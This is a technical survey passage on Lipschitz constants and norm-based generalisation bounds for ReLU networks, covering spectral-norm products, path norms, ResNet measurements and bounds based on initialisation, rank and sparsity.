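Let W_1 be the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), and let W_2 be the single row (0, 10). The first layer sends (a, b) to (10a, 0) before the ReLU. The ReLU leaves the second entry at zero, and W_2 multiplies the first entry by zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. But each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product of the spectral norms is 100. Both matrices have rank 1, so the product of their Frobenius norms is also 100.

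Most cases lie between this one and perfect alignment. For two matrices of rank 1, leaving out the ReLU, the spectral norm of W_2W_1 is ‖W_2‖‖W_1‖ times the cosine of the angle between the direction of W_1's output and the direction to which W_2 responds. The cosine between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 0.03. Misalignment also accounts for the factor of 2 per layer in the random network. The vector that W_1 stretches by 2√2 leaves W_1 in a direction independent of W_2, so W_2 stretches it by only √2, as it does a typical vector.

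Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019), in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, say that products of layer norms measure the weights within each layer but miss how strongly successive layers connect. Their bounds replace every matrix entry with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, and then take a norm. This gives zero for the example above, and path norms work the same way.

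### Units that are switched off

Even perfectly aligned layers can have a product that is far too large. Consider a network with one input, one output and two units in each of its 19 hidden layers:

- The first layer sends the number x to (x, −x).
- Each of the 18 middle layers has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
- The last layer subtracts the second entry from the first.

After every ReLU the signal is (φ(x), φ(−x)). Each middle layer turns this back into (x, −x), so the network outputs x and has Lipschitz constant 1. The spectral norms are √2 for the first and last layers and 2 for the rest, so their product is 2^19, or 524,288. The layers' top singular directions align exactly, so without the ReLUs the network would compute 524,288x. With the ReLUs, at least one of the two units is always off, so each middle layer preserves the signal instead of doubling it.

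For any particular input, a ReLU network equals the product of its weight matrices with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to write the Lipschitz constant as the largest norm of such a product over all activation patterns, the combinations of active and inactive units that inputs can produce. Finding that maximum exactly is NP-hard, so people use upper bounds for large networks.

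The product of spectral norms takes the least computation of these. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that it holds for every activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, so it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative. A method called LipSDP uses the narrower range from 0 to 1 and solves one large optimisation problem for the whole network, with an adjustable number for every hidden unit. It gives the tightest known bound that can be computed in polynomial time, but it is too slow for very large networks. ECLipsE-Fast is a faster, related method that works layer by layer and needs about one norm calculation per layer. Syed and Hu generalise it to a family of bounds and combine them to get tighter results.

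For the small example network that always outputs zero, LipSDP can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, while ECLipsE-Fast gives about 71 instead of 100. For the one that outputs x, neither method can get below 524,288. Like a ReLU, a function that returns its input unchanged has a slope between 0 and 1, so any bound that relies only on this range must also hold for the same network without its ReLUs.

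### Rescaling one unit

Unlike rescaling a whole layer, rescaling a single unit changes the product of norms. Let W_1 be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and W_2 the row (1, 1), so that the network computes φ(a) + φ(b). The product of spectral norms is √2, or 1.41. Now multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

f(a, b) = 0.1 · φ(10a) + φ(b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

The spectral norms are now 10 and about 1.005, and their product is 10.05. The product of Frobenius norms rises from 2 to 10.1. With 1,000 in place of 10, either product would be about 1,000. Every output and margin stays the same, so rescaling can make a bound of this type arbitrarily large without changing the function. A large product may therefore reflect how the weights are scaled, and finding its smallest possible value would require a search over all rescalings. Rescaling does not change path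 norms, so they avoid this problem.

### The product against measured sensitivity

The Jacobian of a network at an input x is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the entries of x. Its spectral norm is the local sensitivity, the largest factor by which the network can scale a tiny change to x. The largest local sensitivity over a set of inputs is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, while the product of layer norms is an upper bound.

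Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both the product of layer norms and the network's local sensitivity to its input. In their smallest test, they trained a fully connected ReLU network to separate three classes of points in a square until it fitted every training point. The product was 389, while the largest local sensitivity at any training point was 136. Because the inputs had only two coordinates, they could also sample a million points across the square, and the largest sensitivity among these was 144. The largest value at the training points was within 6% of this because sensitivity peaks near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to them.

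On this small network the product was too large by a factor of 2.7. On ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product was already of order 10^27 before training, and after training on ImageNet it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the measured sensitivity. The measured value is only a lower limit, because the network could be far more sensitive at an input outside the sample of 200,000 images. Khromov and Singh looked for such inputs on the smaller ResNet18 by blending the 1,000 training images with the highest sensitivity into a million new inputs, and the sensitivities rose by less than a factor of 2. Some unusual input could still have a far higher value, but there is little reason for a guarantee about new data from the same source to depend on one.

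Measuring sensitivity across all of ImageNet would mean computing about 1.2 million Jacobians of size 1,000 × 150,528, almost as much work as a full training run. Some later bounds nevertheless use measured sensitivity in place of the product of layer norms.

### Where training does line up the layers

In one setting, training removes most of the slack. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied networks with a single output and no ReLUs, trained on two classes that a linear predictor can separate. They proved that each weight matrix, divided by its Frobenius norm, approaches a matrix of rank 1, and that the output direction of each layer approaches the input direction of the next. In the limit, the length of W_L⋯W_1 therefore equals the product of the Frobenius norms, and the factor P_F·B/(γ√n) in the peeling bounds becomes the bound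 for the linear predictor that the network computes.

The proof rests on a quantity that training cannot change. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ

keeps its initial value for every pair of neighbouring layers (ᵀ marks the transpose). The loss reaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so this fixed difference eventually becomes negligible. From then on W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ are nearly equal, which means that the layers share their singular values and that the directions where they meet coincide. The last layer is a single row and has rank 1, so all the layers below it must approach rank 1 as well. Ji and Telgarsky also proved a version for gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps.

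Their explicit inequality shows how late this can happen. The squared cosine between neighbouring worst directions is at least

1 − (D + ‖W_{k+1}(0)‖² + ‖W_k(0)‖²)/‖W_{k+1}‖²

where W(0) marks the initial weights and D depends only on them. For a 20-layer linear network of width 1,000 with He initialisation, D is a little over 2,000. The theorem then guarantees a squared cosine of 0.9 only once the spectral norms have grown from 2.8 to more than 140. Alignment may well come sooner than the guarantee, and it would come much sooner from small initial weights.

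Much less is known about ReLU networks. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) proves that layers come to align with their own gradients. In a linear network, this makes neighbouring layers align with each other, because each layer's gradient has rank 1. In a ReLU network, training examples with different activation patterns contribute different rank-1 matrices, and their sum need not have rank 1. For two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights, some results show that the hidden units turn towards a few directions early in training, which is called "early alignment". *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extensions to deeper networks as widely open.

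The experimental evidence is mixed. Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm in its last three layers was far above the minimum possible for matrices of that size. They called this a reduced form of the effect. A high ratio means that each matrix concentrates on a few directions, but it does not measure whether those directions match from one layer to the next.

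In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) measured the alignment between neighbouring weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, all trained with settings close to common practice. For each pair, Yunis computed the cosines between the leading output directions of one matrix and the leading input directions of the next. A weak alignment appeared shortly after training began and then faded. During training the matrices concentrated on fewer directions, more so with weight decay, which should bring the Frobenius norm closer to the spectral norm. But even strong weight decay produced tight alignment only in the language model, and only at the highest setting. The overstatement that comes from assuming that worst directions line up therefore seems to persist in ordinary networks.

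Yunis also trained networks on true and on random labels, and consecutive layers aligned with each other only when the labels were true. The product of norms would then overstate what a network does by more when it has memorised noise than when it has learned a real pattern. Part of any difference between the two networks' bounds could come from this extra overstatement instead of from a difference in the functions they compute.

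### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz limit

Another response is to keep the norms small during training, so that even a loose bound stays low. This is harder for language models, because the attention layers of a standard transformer multiply quantities computed from the input with one another, which leaves the network with no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. In *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, Newhouse (2025) modified the architecture so that it has a finite constant, and capped the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. The resulting bound depends only on the weights and holds for every input. Its values are not directly comparable with the Euclidean ones above, because the size of a token's vector is taken as the root mean square of its entries.

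A later account of the same experiments reports smaller bounds but the same accuracies, where accuracy is the share of next tokens in held-out text that the model predicts correctly.

| Transformer | Lipschitz bound, Newhouse | Lipschitz bound, later account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million weights, Shakespeare | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 145 million weights, internet text | 600 | 10 | 21% |
| 145 million weights, internet text, looser caps | 10^274 | 10^264 | 39.4% |

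The model in the last row matches a well-tuned model without caps, though it took four times as much training text. Neither version of its bound is useful as a guarantee. The later account suggests that the bound may be very loose, because across 393,000 tokens the largest entry in any of the model's internal vectors was 160, compared with 148,480 in the model without caps. This evidence is indirect, since small internal values do not by themselves limit how fast the output can change.

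Capping the norms works much better on small networks. Two fully connected networks in the later account reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the one with capped norms had a bound of 15.2, while the other, trained with a common optimiser and ordinary weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The capped network also lost accuracy more slowly when an attacker made small changes to the images, so at least part of the 500-fold difference in the bounds reflects a difference in how the two functions behave. On the larger transformer, holding the bound at 10 reduced accuracy by almost half.

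## Path norms and how loose they are on real networks

A path norm is computed over routes through a network instead of separate layers. A route starts at one input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at one output. Its value is the product of the weights along it. The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products, and the L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed both in 2015 as training penalties, reasoning that large weights into a unit matter little if every route out of it is weak.

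Suppose W_1 has rows (1, −2) and (3, 0), and W_2 is the row (2, −1). The four routes have weights 2, −4, −3 and 0, so the L1 path norm is 9 and the L2 path norm is √29, or about 5.4.

For a given input, a route is active if every ReLU unit on it is switched on. Each output is a sum over the active routes that end there, and each route contributes its weight times the input coordinate where it starts. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to at most ε times the L1 path norm. The L1 path norm is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant when the change in the input is measured by its largest entry rather than its Euclidean length.

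### One forward pass instead of 10^53 routes

Nobody could list the routes of a real network. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, counted 3.84 × 10^12 of them in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units, and 2.24 × 10^53 in ResNet-18 on images of 32 × 32 pixels. However, a single forward pass gives the L1 path norm:

1. Replace every weight by its absolute value.
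2. Feed in a vector of ones.
3. Add up the outputs.

Because no weight is negative, no ReLU switches off, and the value at each unit is the total weight of the routes that reach it. In the small example, the first layer turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), and the second turns that into 2 · 3 + 1 · 3 = 9. For the L2 path norm, one squares the weights instead and takes the square root of the final sum. Lebeurrier and colleagues counted routes with the same method, setting every weight to 1 so that every route had weight 1 and the L1 path norm was the number of routes.

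The method needs a correction for max-pooling units, which are common in image classifiers and pass on only the largest of their inputs. If two routes of weight 1 meet in such a unit, the forward pass gives max(1, 1) = 1, but the L1 path norm is 2. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* that replacing each maximum with a sum makes the method correct. An average-pooling unit with K inputs is already a weighted sum with weights 1/K, which must also be squared for the L2 norm. Biases (constants added to a unit's input) and skip connections (links that carry a signal past one or more layers) only add routes.

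### The smallest product that rescaling can reach

Rescaling a unit does not change any path norm, because every path through the unit includes one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the scaling factor cancels in their product. The L1 path norm of the network φ(a) + φ(b) stays at 2 under the rescaling that raised its product of spectral norms from 1.41 to 10.05.

Each path norm is at most a matching product of layer norms. For the L1 version, the layer norm is the largest row sum of the weight matrix, meaning the largest total of absolute incoming weights for any unit in that layer. In the forward pass with a vector of ones, the first layer's outputs are at most its largest row sum, and each later layer multiplies the largest entry by at most its own largest row sum. In a network with one output, the final number is the L1 path norm, so it cannot exceed the product of these sums. The same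 argument with squared weights covers the L2 version.

Neyshabur and colleagues showed that the L1 path norm and the product of row sums become equal after a suitable rescaling. The rescaling goes through the hidden units from input to output, divides each unit's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values, and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same sum. Every hidden unit then has the value 1 in the forward pass, and both the path norm and the product reduce to the row sum of the last layer. The L1 path norm is therefore the smallest product of row sums that rescaling can reach or approach, and it can be computed without searching over rescalings.

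The path norm can be much smaller than the product of row sums. The network with W_1 = diag(10, 0) and W_2 = (0, 10) always outputs zero. The forward pass maps (1, 1) to (10, 0) and then to 0, so the path norm is correctly 0, while the product of row sums is 100.

The L1 path norm and the product of *spectral* norms have no such ordering. Suppose 19 identity layers of width 1,000 feed a single output through 1,000 equal weights whose squares sum to 1. The product of spectral norms is 1 and the L1 path norm is about 32. Part of this difference comes from units, because a bound multiplies the spectral product by the length of the input and the path norm by the input's largest entry, which can be up to 32 times smaller here.

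### Where path norms fail

Suppose h hidden units each receive the same input through a weight of 1, and half of them feed the output with weight +1 and half with weight −1. The two halves cancel, so the network computes the zero function. Each of the h routes has absolute weight 1, so the L1 path norm is h and the L2 path norm is √h. Neither norm reflects the cancellation, because both depend only on the absolute values of the route weights. Rescaling cannot reduce either norm, because it leaves every route's weight unchanged.

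Path norms also count paths that can never be active at the same time. A network that carries a number x through 18 middle layers as the pair (φ(x), φ(−x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its product of spectral norms is 524,288. Its L1 path norm is also 524,288, because each middle layer doubles both entries when the weights are replaced by their absolute values. Path norms avoid the overestimate that arises when the directions that successive layers stretch most are not aligned, but they do not avoid the overestimate caused by inactive units.

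In a wide network with random weights, the path norm is loose mainly because it ignores cancellation between routes. With 20 layers of width 1,000 and He initialisation, the absolute weights into each unit add up to about 36, so the L1 path norm for any one output is about 36^20, or 10^31. Yet at a typical input, changing every input coordinate by at most a tiny ε changes that output by at most about 36ε. There are 10^60 routes into each output, with effectively random signs, so nearly all of their total weight cancels. The product of largest row sums is about 5 × 10^31, so the path norm is smaller by less than a factor of 10.

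Another limitation is that a path penalty gives no reason to reuse features, although Neyshabur and colleagues regard reuse as one of the main advantages of deep networks. If one unit feeds two later units, giving each its own copy adds weights to the network but leaves the function, the route weights and the path norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues used such copies to prove that every function a layered ReLU network computes also has a tree-shaped network, in which no hidden unit feeds more than one other, with the smallest possible path norm.

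### An early test on handwritten digits

The first generalisation bound with an L1 path norm came from the 2015 paper. Let d be the number of input coordinates and B_∞ the largest absolute entry of any input. For networks with one output and L1 path norm at most R,

Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^L · R · B_∞ · √(ln(2d)/n)

The factor 2^L makes the bound useless for deep networks, but for two layers it is only 4. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, tested the bound on a two-layer network with 600 hidden units. They trained the network on 55,000 MNIST digits sorted into two classes, so guessing is wrong half the time. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the complexity term is about 0.09 · R/γ, so the bound can beat guessing only if the path norm R is below about 5 times the margin γ.

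The usual random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.04. If both layers start that way, the path norm is about 400 before training, and the bound is already vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy reduced the standard deviation to 0.0001 to see how training changes the bound. It still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. They also understated the bound, because they picked the best γ after training without adding the usual penalty for that choice.

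They then added the path norm to the training objective as a penalty. The bound dropped below 1 only with very strong penalties, and even then it guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The training error settled at about 20% with one such penalty and about 30% with the other. Depth cannot explain why the bound is loose on this network, and a penalty strong enough to shrink the bound also stopped the network from learning the task well.

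Some of a trained network's path norm comes from its random initialisation rather than from training. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses a path norm of the distance from initialisation, which can be much smaller than the standard path norm.

### A bound for networks with skip connections and pooling

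Later proofs removed the exponential factor. Theisen and colleagues extended a sampling argument by Barron and Klusowski. They divide the absolute weight of each route by the L1 path norm V, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. They then draw M routes at random with these probabilities and build a sparse network from how often each connection appears. For a network with one output and input entries between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square error of this substitute is at most Vζ·L/√M. The number ζ is at least 1 and at most roughly the average square root of the hidden widths, and it is smaller when most of the weight is concentrated in a few units. The sparse networks form a finite list, which gives a generalisation bound in the same way as the lists of Bartlett and colleagues.

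Gonon and colleagues proved a bound that also covers biases, skip connections, several outputs and pooling. They start by rescaling the network so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit add up to 1. Then they remove the units one at a time instead of layer by layer, inside an exponential, as Golowich and colleagues had done for plain layered networks. The result is

average generalisation gap ≤ (4B_∞/√n) · C · s · (largest L1 path norm allowed)

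C = √( L · ln((3 + 2P)K) + ln( (3 + 2P)/(1 + P) · d_in · d_out ) )

The average is over draws of the training set, and a standard further step gives a version that holds with high probability. L is the number of layers on the longest route, and d_in and d_out are the numbers of input and output coordinates. P is the number of kinds of max-pooling in the network, and K is the largest number of inputs to one pooling unit (P = 0 and K = 1 without max-pooling). B_∞ must be at least 1. The constant s is the largest possible change in the loss per unit change in the output vector. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, s is √2. For classification error, s is 2/γ, and the bound has an added term equal to the share of training examples with margin at most γ.

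The bound depends on depth only through a square root and on width only through the path norm. The theorem does not cover attention, so it does not apply to transformers. The proof relies on rescaling, so it does not cover smooth activation functions that do not scale as the ReLU does.

### ResNets on ImageNet

For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the layer count is 18, P is 1 and K is 9. The input has 150,528 coordinates and the output has 1,000. With 1,268,355 training images and a largest pixel value of 2.64 after normalisation, the bound is 0.088 times s times the path norm. Since s is √2, this is 0.12 times the path norm. The cross-entropy of these networks on their training data is typically between 1 and 2, so a useful bound has to be of order 1, which requires an L1 path norm of at most about 10.

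Gonon and colleagues computed the path norms of publicly available pretrained ResNets. They also computed an L4 version of the norm, which uses fourth powers and a fourth root.

| Network | Bound without s and path norm | L1 path norm | L2 path norm | L4 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 | 7.2 × 10^−6 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.11 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10^−6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | overflow | 2.0 × 10^8 | 6.7 × 10^−4 |
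| ResNet-101 | 0.19 | overflow | 2.9 × 10^9 | 3.0 × 10^−4 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.23 | overflow | 8.9 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^−4 |

The L1 path norm of ResNet-18 is about 10^29 times too large to give a useful bound. For the deeper networks, the calculation overflowed 32-bit floating point, which has a maximum of about 3.4 × 10^38. Raising the margin γ does not fix this. The largest margin on any training image is about 30, so every image counts as an error when γ is above 30, and at γ = 30 the complexity term is still around 10^28.

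The first column shows that the constants contribute little to the looseness of the bound. A sharper analysis of max-pooling would lower the 0.088 to 0.060. Gonon and colleagues also point out that a max-pooling unit passes on only one of its K inputs, while the path norm includes paths through all of them. Correcting for this might tighten the bound by a factor of about 9 on a ResNet, which has one max-pooling layer. The theorem does not strictly apply, because training used random crops of the images, but this matters little next to a gap of 29 orders of magnitude.

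Removing weights helps far more. Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and then pruned it in rounds. In each round they deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in every convolutional layer and 10% in the last layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. After 19 rounds, about 1.4% of the convolutional weights were left and the L1 path norm had fallen from about 10^30 to about 10^17. Losing a single weight breaks a route through all 17 convolutional layers, so each round destroys most of the routes. But the weakest routes go first, and the norm fell by only half to one order of magnitude per round.

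The pruned networks had higher test accuracy than the original for the first 11 rounds, while the path norm fell by at least five orders of magnitude. So a good classifier does not need a path norm of 10^30. But 10^17 is still 16 orders of magnitude too large, and by round 19 test accuracy had dropped below that of the original, though it was still far better than guessing. When Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on subsets ranging from a half to a thirty-second of the images, the L1 path norm showed no clear trend with the size of the training set and seemed to depend more on the number of passes through the data.

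### The L1 theorem and the L2 numbers

The theorem does not hold for the L2 path norm, although that norm is only 250 for ResNet-18. Replacing a unit that computes φ(x) with the average of h copies leaves the function unchanged and keeps the L1 path norm at 1, but it reduces the L2 path norm to 1/√h, or 0.01 for 10,000 copies. The same copying gets around a limit on the length of each unit's incoming weights. A bound that uses only the L2 path norm therefore cannot hold for all widths, and Neyshabur and colleagues restricted their width-free bound to the L1 version.

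The L1 norm is at most √N times the L2 norm, where N is the number of routes. ResNet-18's L1 norm of 1.3 × 10^30 and L2 norm of 250 therefore imply that it has at least 3 × 10^55 routes. Using this inequality to get a valid bound from the L2 norm would not help, because √N times the L2 norm is at least as large as the L1 norm. Even a theorem that held with the L2 norm and the same constants would give a bound of about 31 on the cross-entropy of ResNet-18, which is still vacuous.

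Most studies that rank trained networks by path norm use the L2 version, so any evidence they give that the norm rises and falls with the generalisation gap is not evidence for the L1 theorem. The L2 values in the table jump by a factor of about two million between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but this jump cannot be attributed to depth alone. ResNet-50 also has three convolutions per block instead of two, and the published weights that Gonon and colleagues used for it came from a newer release.

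A bound based on the *expected* activity of the routes might be much tighter. The L1 path norm allows for an input that activates every route with all signs aligned, but the slopes that matter are those in the regions where real inputs fall. The random-network calculation supports this, since nearly all of its 10^31 comes from routes that cancel at any typical input. Nobody knows whether another training method, perhaps with a path penalty, could produce networks that perform well and have an informative L1 bound.

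### Training with a path penalty

Theorists have meanwhile worked out what such a penalty does to the error. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, studied multilayer networks that minimise the training loss plus λ times a path norm, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The norm is a close variant of the L1 version that uses the Euclidean length of each first-layer unit's weights.) The data are noisy values of an unknown function, and the upper bound on the squared error has two parts. One part measures how well networks of the given width can approximate the function, and it shrinks as the width grows. The other is the smaller of two quantities:

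- roughly the number of weights times (log n)/n, which grows with the width;
- a quantity that does not depend on the width and shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/3) for networks of more than two layers.

So a path penalty can give a guarantee that stays finite however wide the network becomes.

Yu also proved lower bounds on the error. Together with the upper bounds, they show that the error falls, rises and falls again as the width grows, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes when the number of weights times log n is about n. The penalty causes this peak, whereas the common explanation for such peaks is that the network fits the noise in its training data. The guarantee for narrow networks requires a λ that grows with the number of weights, and a large λ pulls the learned function towards zero and away from the truth. For wider networks the width-free guarantee applies with a much weaker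 penalty, so the error drops again. No single λ for all widths can keep the narrow-network guarantee near the peak and also reach the low error of very wide networks.

The peak therefore results from choosing λ so that the guarantees hold. Yu does not claim that it explains the double descent seen in networks trained without a penalty. The theorems show that a path penalty can control the error of a very wide network, but they do not change the finding by Gonon and colleagues that ordinary trained networks have large path norms.

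*Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves upper bounds on the error of networks with one hidden layer, fitted by minimising the squared loss plus an L1 path penalty. Each unit applies the ReLU raised to a power s, and the bounds assume that the true function is smooth and that large noise values are rare.

Lebeurrier and colleagues used paths to speed up training instead. Rescaling the weights leaves the function unchanged but alters the gradient descent steps that follow. A small gradient step changes the vector of path weights by the loss gradient with respect to that vector, multiplied by a matrix that depends on how the weights are scaled. They choose the scaling that brings this matrix as close as possible to the identity, so that training behaves more like gradient descent on the path weights. They do this calculation once, before training, and it takes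 22% to 103% as long as one pass through the data.

On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks scaled this way reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the training data. A convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 77% without the rescaling, although the method is not designed to improve generalisation. The rescaled and unscaled networks in each pair started with the same function and the same path norms, so a path norm measured at the start cannot predict which will do better.

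## Bounds that use initialisation, structure and data to shrink the norm terms

Much of the size of a weight norm is unrelated to learning. The random 20-layer network described earlier has a product of spectral norms of about 10^9 before training starts. Later bounds replace such excess terms, one at a time, with smaller ones. These bounds usually have a limitation. For example, the theorem may hold only for one hidden layer, or the guarantee may apply to an altered copy of the trained network.

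### Distance from the starting weights

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 at many widths. These networks have the form f(x) = W_2 φ(W_1 x), where φ is the ReLU, and W_1⁰ denotes the hidden weights before training. Test error kept falling as the width grew, even once the networks were wide enough to fit every training image. The spectral and Frobenius norms of W_1 fell at first and then rose with width, so a bound built on them eventually rises while test error falls. The distance from initialisation, ‖W_1 − W_1⁰‖_F, kept falling as the width grew.

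The starting weights caused the rise, because each extra unit adds another row of random numbers. In narrow networks, a unit's trained weights ended up almost at right angles to its starting weights, while in the widest networks the two were nearly parallel. The norm of the output layer W_2, by contrast, was close to its distance from initialisation, and both shrank as the network got wider. Neyshabur and colleagues explain the pattern with a limiting case in which the hidden layer has infinitely many random units. That layer would already contain every feature the task could need, so training would only have to choose among them by adjusting the output weights.

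Their proof limits each hidden unit separately. Unit j may move at most β_j from its starting weights, and its outgoing weights may have length at most α_j. A unit then adds about α_j β_j to the complexity, plus a term for what it computed at the start. Earlier proofs treated a whole layer as one Lipschitz function, which ignores the fact that the output is a sum over units. With k classes, the result is

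true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( √k · ‖W_2‖_F · (‖W_1 − W_1⁰‖_F + ‖W_1⁰‖) · B/(γ√n) + √(h/n) )

The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues improves on the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which can also measure distance from the starting weights but adds up the distances that the rows moved. If all 10,000 units of a layer move equally far, that sum is 100 times the Frobenius distance. In the experiments, the new bound fell with width, as the test error did, while the older ones rose. For starting weights of zero, Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the complexity that matches the main term of their bound.

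The √(h/n) term comes from covering all possible values of the 2h limits α_j and β_j, which nobody knows before training. On CIFAR-10, this term alone reaches 1 at a width of 50,000. Neyshabur and colleagues suspect that it is an artefact of the proof, and they give a second version of the bound that removes it for wide networks but has a weaker main term.

Magen and Shamir (2023) proved a bound with no such term. It applies to networks with one output and a smooth activation function, so it excludes the ReLU. Its main term, as *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* restates it, is of order

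‖W_2‖_F · B · ( ‖W_1⁰‖ + (1 + s) · R · (1 + ‖W_1⁰‖B) ) / √n

where R is the largest allowed distance from initialisation, s measures how fast the slope of the activation can change, and the slope itself is at most 1. The spectral norm of the starting weights multiplies the distance here, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues only add the two.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* covers any activation function with bounded slope, including the ReLU. It replaces the product of Frobenius norms with the path norm of the distance from initialisation:

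D = Σ_j (sum of the absolute outgoing weights of unit j) · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖

where w_j holds the incoming weights of unit j. A unit that has not moved adds nothing to D, however large its weights are. D is at most √k · ‖W_2‖_F · ‖W_1 − W_1⁰‖_F and can be much smaller. If all outgoing weights are equal and only one of h units moves, D is smaller than that product by a factor of √h. For a loss with slope at most 1, the bound is

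generalisation gap ≤ Õ( √k · ‖W_2‖_F · A/√n + D · B/√n )

plus the usual term for an unlucky draw. A is the root-mean-square length of the starting hidden layer's output on the training inputs. If each starting weight has variance 2/h, A is close to the input length at every width. The proof separates units that barely moved from the others and sorts the others into groups by how far they moved, doubling the distance from one group to the next. Covering all the groups and units costs only a logarithm of the width.

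The experiments used two easy tasks: distinguishing 1s from 7s on MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars on CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The widths ran from 64 to 262,144 on MNIST and from 64 to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The widest network had about 268 million hidden weights, or about 20,000 per training image. With every constant included, the new bound stayed below 1 in all settings, and none of the older bounds did.

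Two details weaken this result. With two classes, a bound has to be below 0.5, not just below 1, to beat guessing. Training also stopped once the training error fell below 10% or after a fixed number of passes through the data, so the networks did not have to interpolate. More training moves the weights further from their initialisation, and this distance tends to grow with n, which can cancel part of the gain from 1/√n.

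### Low rank, few connections and shared filters

Even a bound that starts from zero can gain if the trained matrices are simple. For networks without ReLUs there is an exact reason to expect this, which Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use as their motivation. Suppose an L-layer linear network computes a matrix with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on. The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce it is

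L · (σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + …)

If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, the bracket is 10.1 for two layers and 2.05 for 20 layers. The second figure is close to the rank of 2. In a deep linear network, weight decay therefore comes close to penalising the rank. For ReLU networks, theorists have proved similar results only under special conditions.

The bound uses a soft version of the rank. For a number p between 0 and 2, let r_l be the sum of the p-th powers of W_l's singular values, divided by the p-th power of the largest one. At p = 0 this is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm. The proof splits each matrix at a threshold. Few singular values lie above it, so they form a low-rank matrix, which the proof handles by counting its free parameters. The rest form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, which a norm-based list covers cheaply. With the same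 p and width h in every layer, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a term of order √(L³/n), the bound is

(L/γ)^(p/(p+2)) · √( (L/n) · Σ_l (B P_S)^(2p/(p+2)) · r_l^(2/(p+2)) · (2h)^(1+p/(p+2)) )

P_S is the product of spectral norms, as before. A small p nearly removes its effect. At p = 0.1, for example, a product of 10^9 contributes a factor of only 2.7. At p = 0 the product disappears, and the number of examples needed is of order hrL² for layers of rank r, compared with h²L² for a bound based on the total number of weights. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training.

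Ledent and colleagues usually get better results when they measure the weights from zero rather than from initialisation. Subtracting a random starting matrix from a low-rank matrix generally leaves a full-rank one, so the reductions from low rank and from a short distance to initialisation cannot simply be combined.

A matrix can also be simple because most of its entries are zero. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, apply the same splitting argument to single weights, separating a few large ones from many small ones. When the small ones are exactly zero, the bound becomes

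generalisation gap ≤ Õ( √(L · S/n) + L/√n )

where S is the number of non-zero weights. Rank and sparsity reward different matrices. A diagonal 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has only 1,000 non-zero entries but full rank, while a matrix of rank 1 can have a million non-zero entries.

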